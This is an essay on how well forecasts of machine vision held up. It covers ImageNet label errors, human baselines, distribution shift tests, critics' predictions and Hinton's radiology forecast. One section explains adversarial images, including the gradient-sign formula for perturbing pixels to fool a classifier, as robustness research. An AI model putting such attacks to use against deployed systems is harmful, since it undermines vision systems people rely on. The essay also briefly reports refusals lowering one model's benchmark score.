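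Bad labels don't account for all the remaining errors. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large Google vision transformer made on 20,000 relabelled photographs. In one case, the reviewers confirmed the model's answer of "taxi" for a yellow car with no sign on it by identifying the city from a bridge in the background and looking up its taxis. They decided that 44% of the apparent mistakes were correct, unclear or the fault of the label, which raised the model's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. But about 40% of the real mistakes, such as calling a tray of dough a jigsaw puzzle, would be obvious to a person who knew the categories.

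### A harder task still had room

By the early 2020s, ImageNet no longer separated good systems from better ones, but harder tasks still did. One was the segmentation benchmark ADE20k, which is scored by the same overlap ratio used for boxes, averaged over the categories. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 55.9% for its network with only a simple added layer, compared with 49.5% for DINOv2. The best result by any system at the time was 63.0%.

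One experiment from the same work shows that, by this stage, ImageNet accuracy could fail to reflect a large improvement. Adding a training step that keeps the network's descriptions of neighbouring patches consistent raised the ADE20k score from 50.3% to 55.7% and cut the error in estimating indoor distances by 8%. ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%.

### Crossing the human range

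AI Impacts used ImageNet to estimate how long machines take to pass through the range of human ability. Machines reached the level of untrained people in 2012, over 14 years after LeNet, a convolutional network from 1998. They reached the level of a trained person three years later, in 2015, and continued to improve over the next five years, to 2020.

The three-year figure is based on very few people's scores. The lower end of the human range is the median of five volunteers, who had no time limit and scored between 74% and 89%. The 2013 contest winner scored 88.3%, just below the best volunteer. The upper end is the score of the single annotator behind the 5.1% human error rate. If AI Impacts had instead used the best of the five people whom Shankar and colleagues trained, machines would have taken eight years, until 2020, to cross the range. The best model in 2020 still scored lower on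 the corrected labels, 95.5% against that person's 97.3%, but the gap was within the margin of error. All five trained people scored 3 to 9 percentage points higher than the systems that prompted the first claims of superhuman accuracy in early 2015.

People also objected, as soon as those claims appeared, that ImageNet is an odd test of sight. Of its 1,000 categories, 410 are animals, many of them dog breeds, and few people ever need to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier. To give their labellers a fair chance, Shankar and colleagues wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. The labellers still made more mistakes on animals than on objects. On the 590 object categories, the best labeller scored above 99%, while the best network scored 95%.

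The objection has force, though telling breeds apart is also a visual skill, and machines did become better at it than most people. The objection undermines the idea of a single date when machines overtook people. On this test, machines overtook people at naming dogs years before they came close at naming household objects, and an average over 1,000 categories hides that difference.

### New photographs of the same things

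A benchmark score is useful to a forecaster only if it carries over to pictures outside the benchmark. Recht and colleagues tested this with the mildest change they could think of, a new ImageNet test set built by the original procedure. They took photographs from the same website, uploaded in a similar period, and gave online workers the same selection task and instructions. Then they ran existing models on 10,000 of the new pictures.

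Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and the drop in its top-5 accuracy was equal to about five years of progress. The obvious suspicion was that researchers had tuned their systems to the old test pictures over a decade of repeated use. If so, the most recent models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them. But the results lay close to a straight line:

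new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old pictures would score 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score 68.6%. For each point models gained on the old pictures, they gained slightly more than a point on the new ones, and their ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and that tuning models to the old test explained little of the drop.

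The new pictures were no harder for people. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, each of the five labellers had scores on the two sets that were within about a point of each other, while the models still lost 5 to 8 points after experts had corrected the labels in both sets. So poor labels in the new set caused part of the original drop, but part of it was real. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on, and here the difference was so small that people didn't notice it.

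*ObjectNet* (2019) was a much harsher test. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues pointed out that photographs on the web usually show chairs upright, from the front and in dining rooms, so a network can score well by relying on those patterns. They paid people to photograph objects at home according to random instructions, such as to lay a chair on its back on a bed and photograph it from above. The 50,000 pictures they collected cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, leading networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

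Some of that drop came from the test method. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, objected that the test had applied classifiers to whole cluttered scenes instead of to the object in question. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), showing the network the object on its own removes much of the drop. That weakens the claim that networks fail on unusual angles, but people have no trouble with clutter either.

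Later models have made up most of this loss. The table gives results from *Perception Encoder* (2025) for three sizes of a Meta network trained on 5.4 billion captioned web images using CLIP's method. ImageNet-A, in the last column, is a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that an earlier standard network misclassified.

| Weights in image network | ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet | ObjectNet (shared categories) | ImageNet-A |
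|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 78.4% | 71.7% | 71.9% | 62.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 83.5% | 77.9% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| 1.9 billion | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% | 92.6% |

The largest network scores 80.2% on the rebuilt test, above the 74.6% predicted by the 2019 formula. Its ObjectNet score is higher than its ImageNet score, but falls to 79.0% when all 313 ObjectNet categories are included. The harder tests also show larger differences between networks than ImageNet does. The largest network beats the smallest by 7 points on ImageNet and by 30 on ImageNet-A. Further training on 22 million captioned videos raised the largest network's accuracy by 0.2 points on ImageNet and 1.1 on ObjectNet, possibly because video shows things from more angles.

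Training on billions of web images mostly works by making fewer pictures unfamiliar, not by helping models cope with unfamiliar ones, so distribution shift can't yet be called solved. Label errors are also starting to limit these tests, as they did ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels (nearly 6%) are wrong, so a score of 92.6% is already close to the ceiling.

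### Pictures made to deceive

Adversarial images test something else. An attacker takes a photograph that a network classifies correctly and alters it, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network gets it wrong. The simplest method uses the same calculation as training but leaves the weights alone. The attacker works out how the loss L changes with each pixel value x and adjusts the pixels to raise it:

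x ← x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here ε is the largest change allowed, for instance 4/255, or four steps on the 255-step brightness scale. Such small changes work because they all push in the same direction. If each of the 363 weights in one of AlexNet's first-layer filters had a size of 0.1, random changes of 4/255 would mostly cancel out and shift the filter's total by about 0.03. Changes chosen by the formula would shift it by 363 × 0.1 × 4/255, or about 0.57.

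The main defence is to train the network on altered pictures as well. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that two passes of such training made several CLIP models much harder to fool with changes of 2/255 and 4/255, but lowered their accuracy on ordinary pictures. Researchers have known about this trade-off for years, and forecasters have tried to predict how fast it would ease. A high score on ordinary photographs is still weak evidence that a network is safe from an attacker, who can tailor each picture to that network.

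### Easy questions in 2026

By 2026 researchers were looking for questions that people find easy but the leading multimodal models still get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 such questions, 316 of them with an image. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

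The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The stricter score is the chance that a model answers correctly four times on each of the four variants, 16 answers in all. If a model is right on c of its six attempts at a question, the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all right is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. For six out of six this is 1, and for five out of six it is 5/15, so one slip cuts a question's score to a third. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the family's score. On this measure the five best models averaged 86%.

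GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on the strict measure. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have answered correctly 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time. But its errors cluster on certain questions, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Weaker models' answers change more from one attempt to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try and 63.0% on the strict measure, and a few refusals account for 4.4 points of that gap.

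Kelly and colleagues also gave the original question in each family to four people, who had pen and paper but no calculator, and the average person got 90.8% right. That is lower than the best models' single-try score, even though the team had already dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved. Nobody asked people to answer repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

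People and models differ more clearly in which questions they tend to get wrong. Across the larger pool of candidate questions, people were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and symbol manipulation, while the models showed the reverse order. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. These were mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects, and more than half of the counting errors were off by one. Extra reasoning hardly helped on vision questions. Cutting the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reduced its strict score on mathematical questions from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on vision questions only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

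A second test from the same month gives a much lower estimate of how well machines see. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 short questions about images, keeping only those that three people, working separately, had all answered correctly. This shows that people can answer each question, but not how an average person would score on the whole set. The best of the eight models tested, GPT-6 Astra, scored 65.6%, with a question counted as correct if any one of three attempts was right. It scored 27.5% on counting, also the highest of the eight.

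The same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 96.8% on a single try at Humanity's First Exam. Part of the difference is that 42% of the exam's questions have no image. The way the questions were selected probably matters more. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of a panel of models had got wrong in the spring and summer of 2026, and most of the models they later scored were newer than that panel. Su and colleagues removed the items that current models had already mastered, so their score covers only the items that remained. Neither the 97% nor the 66% measures the share of everyday visual tasks that a machine can do.

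## Were the early doubts about machine vision and deep learning borne out?

While the scores were rising, some well-informed people argued that machines were still very far from seeing as people do, or that deep learning would soon stall. Doubts, like promises, need clear criteria for judging whether they were right, but few of the best-known ones specified a task, a standard and a date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did put dates on his. For the others, it helps to separate the writer's claims about the systems of the time from his predictions.

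### Rules for a left turn

In *The New Division of Labor*, a 2004 book about which kinds of work computers would take over, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers do well at tasks people can reduce to rules. They gave driving in traffic as an example of a task that people can't reduce to rules. A driver turning left across oncoming cars has to weigh so many things at once that Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering rules that would reproduce the driver's behaviour.

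Levy and Murnane thought computers would struggle with tasks that had no known rules, which was reasonable on the evidence of 2004. They were right about the rules, since nobody has written down a complete set for recognising a pedestrian, let alone for judging whether an approaching car is about to slow down. But robotaxis can now turn left across traffic, within the limits of Level 4, because networks can learn much of the task from examples.

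The doubt came with no date, so whether it was right depends on the period considered. It was right about the first ten years, since no company was running a driverless taxi service in 2014, but wrong as a claim about what computers could ever do.

### The toe on the scale

Andrej Karpathy, who later supplied the 5.1% human error rate on ImageNet, described his own doubts in October 2012. Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, asked what a computer would need to know to understand a funny photograph of President Obama. He listed roughly these steps:

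- The picture shows several people in a hallway.
- There are three mirrors, so some of the people are reflections.
- One man is Obama, recognisable from a few pixels and from the suits around him.
- Another man is standing on a scale, which takes up only a few white pixels.
- Obama has a foot on the scale as well.
- A scale measures force, so it will show too high a weight.
- The man on the scale can't see the foot and probably won't feel it.
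- People are self-conscious about their weight, so the reading will confuse him.
- The people behind him find his coming confusion funny.
- It's a little funnier because the culprit is the president.

In the leading tests of 2012, a system only had to produce a label or draw a box around an object, and Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with this task. He thought crucial pieces were missing, and that a computer might need a body and years of experience in the world. He had heard people argue that far more images, video and text, along with a better training method, would be enough.

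Karpathy was right about the systems of 2012, but only partly right about what it would take to improve them. Multimodal language models have no body, and they came out of roughly the approach he doubted: many more pictures, a great deal of text and a training method based on predicting words. But he also wrote that finding the right training data would be as big a problem as the reasoning itself, and this held up well. He couldn't see how anyone would collect data on how a scale works, but people had already explained scales, and most other everyday objects, in text on the web.

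The forecast "very, very far" doesn't specify a date. Open models that could answer questions about any photograph appeared in 2023, eleven years after the post.

The photograph itself is no longer a good test. Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy’s “State of Computer Vision and AI”*, went back to it to look at twelve years of progress, and printed it with a caption that explains the joke. The caption names the man on the scale as Marvin Nicholson, the president's trip director, and describes Obama as jokingly putting a toe on it. That picture and Karpathy's list had been on the open web for more than a decade, so they were almost certainly in the training data of the models people now try them on. A model that explains the joke may be remembering it. (The caption also places the scene in a volleyball locker room in Texas, whereas Karpathy had taken it for a hallway.)

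A fairer test would use two new photographs, one with a bystander's foot on the scale and one with the foot just beside it. A model relying on the famous story would describe a prank in both.

Tests on newer pictures suggest that, of Karpathy's steps, counting the mirrors or noticing exactly where the foot is may now be harder for a model than explaining why people are laughing. One might expect the reverse, since he described the pixels as the tip of an iceberg, with knowledge of physics and people underneath. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the 2026 benchmark of easy questions, the models' mistakes were mostly errors of perception, such as miscounted objects.

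### Five years and a research team

In September 2014 the web comic xkcd ran a strip about an app for photographers. The programmer says that checking whether a picture was taken in a national park is easy, but that checking whether it shows a bird will need a research team and five years.

By 25 October The Next Web (2014) was reporting on Park or Bird, a website from the photo-sharing company Flickr that did both. The park half needed only a map and the location stored with the photograph. For the bird half, as Flickr's *Introducing* explains, the company's vision team had already spent about a year on a convolutional network that could recognise more than 1,000 things, and birds were among them. The network turns each picture into a short list of numbers, x. A separate yes-or-no classifier for each category then works on that list. In its simplest form it computes

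score = w · x + b

and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Only the weights w and the number b are specific to birds, so the network itself needed no changes for the new site. A Flickr engineer told The Next Web that the same technology was already processing every photograph that users uploaded, to improve search.

Others besides Flickr were also identifying birds in photographs. *Identifying birds, butterflies, and wildflowers with a snap* (Nouri, 2014), posted eleven days before the strip, described Twitter bots that used deep learning to name the species in users' photographs. *Birdsnap* (Berg, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented an online field guide to 500 North American bird species. Telling those species apart is harder than telling birds from everything else.

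The cartoon was wrong about what was possible when it appeared in September 2014, but the joke worked because few people outside the field had noticed the progress. Its estimate of the effort needed from scratch was about right. Several research teams had largely solved the problem within five years of ImageNet's release in 2009.

The strip gave no accuracy target, and what counts as "working" depends on the use. A classifier that correctly tags 95% of bird photographs as "bird" and wrongly tags 5% of other photographs would look excellent on a demonstration site where visitors try a few photographs each. But if only 20 of every 1,000 uploaded photographs showed a bird, it would tag 19 of them correctly and 49 others wrongly, so only 28% of the photographs it tagged "bird" would contain one.

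### Ten weaknesses

Two longer critiques appeared in 2018, when deep learning had dominated vision for about five years. In January, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, published a list of ten weaknesses in deep learning. In May, Filip Piekniewski, a vision researcher, predicted an "AI winter", a collapse in interest and funding. As an alternative, Marcus had long argued for combining neural networks with explicit rules, while Piekniewski was developing his own vision system, based on predicting everything the machine would perceive next.

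Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, traced most of the weaknesses to networks' poor generalization to inputs unlike their training examples. He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to copy a number from input to output, f(x) = x, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks learned the training examples and could copy some even numbers they had not been trained on, but they failed on every odd number. For example, a network given 15 might answer 14.

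This follows from the training rule in the first section. For a weight leaving an input unit, the gradient ∂L/∂w is an error signal multiplied by the input. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so during training the input unit for the last digit was always 0. The gradient for every weight leaving that unit was therefore also 0, and those weights never changed. The output unit for the last digit learned to stay off, because off was always the correct answer. When the network received 15, or 1111, it returned 1110, which is 14. Marcus concluded that networks do well close to their training examples and break down further away, and that adding layers doesn't help.

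Nine of his ten headings include the words "thus far", so strictly they are claims about 2018 rather than predictions. The table shows how six of them stood by 2026.

| Weakness in 2018 | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Needs very many examples | Training sets grew from about a million pictures to billions, but hand labels became much less important |
| Copes badly with changed conditions | Much better, with losses remaining on unfamiliar pictures |
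| Cannot draw open-ended inferences | No longer true of the best language models |
| Gives little insight into how it reaches an answer | Still largely true |
| Easy to fool on purpose | Still true |
| Hard to engineer with guarantees | Still true |

A seventh claim, that deep learning presumes a largely stable world, is close to the one in the second row. The remaining three are that networks have no natural way to handle hierarchy, little connection to prior knowledge and no built-in distinction between cause and correlation. These are claims about how networks represent things, and test scores can't settle them, because a model may answer questions about causes correctly without having the kind of internal representation Marcus wanted.

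Evidence soon supported Marcus's doubts about how networks handle changed conditions. ObjectNet appeared the following year, and networks did much worse on its oddly placed objects, though this was partly due to the test method. Marcus also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's makers, and two colleagues, who thought convolutional networks' difficulty with new viewpoints might lead to "their demise". Yet convolutional networks survived, and Meta's later vision transformers recovered most of the lost accuracy on ObjectNet after training on billions of captioned images. This was like adding the odd numbers to the training set in the 1997 experiment. Marcus had identified a real limit, but he underestimated how far developers could get by collecting more examples.

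Marcus was most clearly wrong about training without labels. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer, were recommending it in 2017, for instance by having a network predict the next frame of a video. Marcus thought the idea was useful but didn't see it as progress towards open-ended inference, interpretability or easier debugging. Language models learn in much the same way, by predicting the next word, and they have improved most at open-ended inference. Marcus had given examples of everyday questions that deep learning could do little to answer, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Current models answer these easily. They could have been trained on those questions, but the best models also got nearly all the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right on a single try. They did less well when they had to answer consistently, which gives some support to his complaint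 that the answers "often cannot be fully trusted". He was also right about interpretability and debugging.

Marcus has not withdrawn the argument. His 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, recommends deep learning for low-stakes jobs where rough results are good enough, such as tagging photographs. In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he wrote that he would "absolutely raise the same concerns".

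Marcus's proposed remedy in 2018 was to join networks to symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to symbols, as an ordinary computer program does. Marcus (2025) argues in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that OpenAI and xAI have in effect done this. He has a point, since leading models can now write a program, run it and use the result, and a program is symbolic by his 2018 description. But a network determines what program to write, and that takes the kind of abstract reasoning he expected networks to be bad at. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a hybrid system. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, still reject the view that scaling is enough, and cite continuing trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

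### Was progress about to stop?

Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and quoted François Chollet, a Google researcher, who thought vision and speech had reached diminishing returns in 2016 and 2017. That was a fair reading of ImageNet, where the winning entries' error rate fell more slowly after 2015, though faulty labels may explain part of the slowdown. But scores on outlining objects and on unusual photographs rose for years afterwards, so vision as a whole did not stall.

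Piekniewski (2018) was more specific in *AI winter is well on its way*, the full text of which appears in VentureBeat as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018). He asked whether a network a thousand times bigger than AlexNet would give qualitatively better results, and answered "Apparently not". He noted that image classifiers had stopped improving much once they used about 100 times as much computing as AlexNet. He wrote that more computing would achieve little without at least ten times as much data, which in practice only simulated games could supply.

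The first half of that argument was right, since vision transformers did need far more data before they outperformed convolutional networks. The second half was wrong, because the web had enough data. CLIP's training set was more than 300 times as large as ImageNet's, and the one Meta used later was about 4,500 times as large. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that larger computers and datasets account for about two thirds of the improvement on ImageNet between ResNet and the best vision transformer of 2022, and that new designs account for the rest. Piekniewski was therefore right that simply enlarging AlexNet would not have been enough.

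Five months later, Piekniewski (2018) made another forecast in *AI winter*. Karpathy, by then at Tesla, was promoting "software 2.0", his name for replacing hand-written programs with trained networks. Piekniewski was "pretty certain" that it would fail like a 1980s project to build computers that program themselves. Instead, trained networks took over more and more of the work in vision. In the same post, he wrote that no AI had solved the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* when he last checked. Within three days he added a correction saying that OpenAI had solved it, and he later added another crediting Uber's laboratory too.

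In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus concedes that his 2022 essay did not specifically predict one more giant leap across the board and then no more. He thinks this is what happened, with GPT-4 as the leap, and that it is broadly consistent with his warnings. That is a generous assessment of his warning that deep learning was hitting a wall. His claim is also narrower than the one he made in 2018, since it concerns what developers gain from enlarging language models alone, and he counts the later reasoning models as improvements only in certain areas, such as coding and mathematics. OpenAI's models have improved faster since early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a general slowdown, though it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from size.

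### Would the money run out?

Both critics warned about funding. Marcus wrote that if driverless cars disappointed, the whole field could face a sharp downturn in popularity and funding. Piekniewski was more confident, comparing the coming AI winter to a stock market crash, almost certain but impossible to time. He added that it might come "sooner rather than later".

"Almost certain at some point" is a very safe forecast. AI had been through two winters since researchers gave the field its name in 1956, in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993 by the dates in *The prospect of an AI winter*. Treat winters as random events that start at that average rate, two in 62 years, and the chance that at least one starts within t years is

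1 − e^(−2t/62)

This gives a 24% chance of a winter between mid-2018 and the end of 2026, and an 80% chance over 50 years. Two cases are far too few for a reliable rate, but they show that someone who knew nothing about deep learning could have predicted an eventual winter. A forecast made in 2018 was therefore informative only if it put the winter in the near future.

Some of Piekniewski's evidence that an AI winter was near was weak. He counted how often Andrew Ng, a prominent champion of deep learning, posted on Twitter, and found that the rate fell from 0.80 posts a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018. But by the same count, Ng posted 0.32 times a day in 2015, in the middle of the boom. Piekniewski also took LeCun's move from head of research to chief scientist at Facebook as one of several signs that corporate interest was declining.

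*The prospect of an AI winter* defines such a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment. No such fall had happened by late 2026. Even Marcus (2026), a sceptic, complains in *The great Generative AI unraveling* of "the trillions being invested". Developers of driverless cars did miss many of their deadlines, so the condition in Marcus's warning was largely met, but the downturn didn't follow. Investors had found another use for deep learning in language models.

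Piekniewski has since conceded that his timing was off, but he has kept his thesis. In October 2018 he complained that readers had wrongly taken him to say the hype was already declining, and he now expected the bubble to take a while to deflate. In *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality*, Piekniewski (2021) admitted that the collapse had taken longer than he anticipated, but said he was still fairly convinced that failed self-driving cars would bring it about. He also made a positive forecast, that although drivers' jobs were safe for now, there was a "high chance" of getting rid of cashiers, a business his own company was in, but shops still employ cashiers. In *Farcical Self-Delusion*, Piekniewski bases his distrust of automated driving on a technical claim that could be true whether or not investors lose interest. He argues that current methods wrongly assume the things in the world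 fall into compact, stable categories.

*The prospect of an AI winter* gives a 5% chance of a winter by 2030. The forecast's Brier score will be 0.0025 if no winter comes by then and about 0.90 if one does.

The question was open again in November 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, wrote that the AI bubble appeared to have popped, and noted that shares in Oracle, a software and computing company, had fallen about 61% since he called its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble". A fall in share prices is not a fall in investment, though it may lead to one. His reasons had also changed since 2018. Since 2023 he had warned that AI companies' methods and data were so similar that none could keep a lead, and that price wars would leave them little profit. If investment collapses for that reason, it will bear out his warnings about the business much better than the 2018 argument that the technology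 was nearing its limits.

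## Was it right to predict in 2016 that AI would soon outdo radiologists?

Marcus and Piekniewski expected too little of deep learning, but critics often accuse Geoffrey Hinton of expecting too much. In 2016 he told an audience that "people should stop training radiologists now", meaning the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years because it would get far more experience, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, remembers Hinton's "extraordinary confidence" and no objection from the other AI researchers on stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio.

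### Two claims and two deadlines

The remark combines a prediction about accuracy with advice about training, and Gans judges them separately. The advice depends on a second prediction, that hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists. The first prediction could come true without the second, because hospitals could remain short of radiologists even if a machine read scans better than any doctor.

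Hinton did not specify what would count as his prediction coming true. The radiology news site AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* interprets it as covering everything radiologists do. A forum post, *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, allows him the full ten years but sets a demanding test. By November 2026, deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from any legal requirement for a doctor. Hinton himself now says he meant only image analysis. Whether he was right depends heavily on which images and which radiologists one has in mind.

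| Claim | 2021 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats radiologists at finding one common condition in test images | True for some conditions | True for many |
| AI beats most radiologists at reading whole scans of one body region | False | True of abdominal CT, in one study |
| AI beats radiologists on difficult cases of all kinds | False | False |
| Hospitals need fewer radiologists | False | False |

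The advice about training covers a longer period than the table, because radiologists take so long to train. A doctor who wrote in The New Republic in October 2024 was a third-year college student when Hinton spoke, and was still in the second year of residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. Anyone who chose the career in 2016 would be working into the 2050s, so a fall in demand in the 2030s could still make the advice look sensible for some of them.

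### One finding at a time

The best evidence for Hinton's forecast, which had a 2021 deadline, is CheXNet, a network that researchers released in 2017 after training it on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists, according to Mousa's 2025 article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in the magazine Works in Progress. Companies have since built programs that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases.

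These results concern selected images and one question at a time. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a 2026 review, reports mixed results even for broken bones, one of the most common uses. Commercial programs working alone found 87 to 92% of fractures. In one emergency department, a program found 87.5% of fractures and an expert radiologist found 77.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same program found only 60% of dislocations and 25% of joint effusions (fluid in a joint). In another study, which used CT scans to establish the right answers, the radiologist did better on every measure, with an accuracy of 90% against the program's 76%.

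As with ImageNet, the result depends heavily on which humans the AI is compared with. On chest X-rays, the review reports that AI found 64.4% of the abnormalities, more than emergency doctors (49.2%) but fewer than an expert radiologist (83.9%).

### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence about AI in medical practice comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

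The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that screening missed and that came to light before the next screening round or within two years. This is a better test than counting the tumours an AI finds, because it depends on what later happened to the women. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported these results:

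| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that AI was not much worse, which was defined in advance as raising the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is just under 1.20, so AI met that standard. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

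The improvement in sensitivity is statistically firmer but needs careful interpretation. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Together with the sensitivities, these figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which agrees with the 29% increase that ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) quotes from an earlier analysis. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some of these women will have benefited from earlier treatment, while others may have had tumours that grew too slowly ever to harm them. Two years is too short to tell how many were in each group.

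The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram, so it can't show that AI alone reads better than a radiologist. ICT&health also reports that AI cut the number of readings by 44%, which works out at about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of two. That saves a lot of labour in a specialty with too few doctors, and for this one task it comes close to what Hinton had in mind.

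An earlier generation of software failed at the same task. US regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began paying radiologists $7 extra to use it. By 2010 they were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, where those that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. Early trials of that software had also looked good, so a randomised trial in routine screening is stronger evidence than another benchmark.

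### Whole scans and hard cases

Until recently a medical imaging program usually looked for one disease. In September 2026 Alibaba's research institute, the DAMO Academy, and a hospital in Hangzhou published RADAR, a model that checks abdominal CT scans for 146 conditions in 18 organs and other structures. Its training resembles CLIP's, with radiologists' reports in place of web captions. *RADAR*, the paper in *Science*, reports a training set of more than 400,000 examinations. A radiologist who read 20 such scans a day, 250 days a year, would need 80 years to see that many, so Hinton was right that machines would get far more experience than radiologists.

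The team tested RADAR against 26 radiologists from 14 institutions on scans from 300 patients. According to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a Chinese news report, RADAR performed better on average than all 15 junior radiologists and eight of the 11 senior ones. In a separate evaluation on nearly 40,000 examinations, its average AUC was 0.913, which means that given one patient with a condition and one without it, the model assigns the higher score to the one with the condition about 91% of the time. The radiologists in the comparison didn't have the patients' symptoms, history and blood tests, as they would in practice. Even so, no system from 2021 could have attempted this test.

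General-purpose models do worse on difficult cases. In September 2025 a group at Ashoka University in India released *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a benchmark of 50 hard cases. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, Singh (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Gemini 3.0 Pro had scored 51%.

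The group's 2026 version has 200 cases and scores confidence as well as accuracy. A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone the gap had nearly closed, with Gemini 3 Pro just behind the radiologists. But the models gave many wrong answers with high confidence, and a hospital can't easily pass difficult cases to a doctor if the model doesn't flag them.

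*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven leading systems on 32 real cases, each with a feature chosen to defeat pattern-matching, and found a more specific fault. The models tended to stop at the first abnormality they found. Both benchmarks consist of unusually difficult cases, and the models look much stronger on more conventional material. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (*AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, 2026) found that AI could match the standard of Japan's specialist exam while interpreting the images directly.

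### What happened to the jobs

The prediction about jobs was much less accurate. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and Mousa reports that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists earned an average of $520,000, making radiology the second-best-paid medical specialty. Their average pay was 48% higher than in 2015, but US consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same period, so the real increase was less than 10%. Dans (2026) writes in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* that demand for radiologists grew 26% in the ten years since the forecast.

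Hospitals are also short of imaging technologists, the staff who operate the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) puts the shortage in the San Francisco Bay Area at 600. Hinton made no forecast about this profession, but the shortage is another sign that the volume of scanning has outgrown the workforce.

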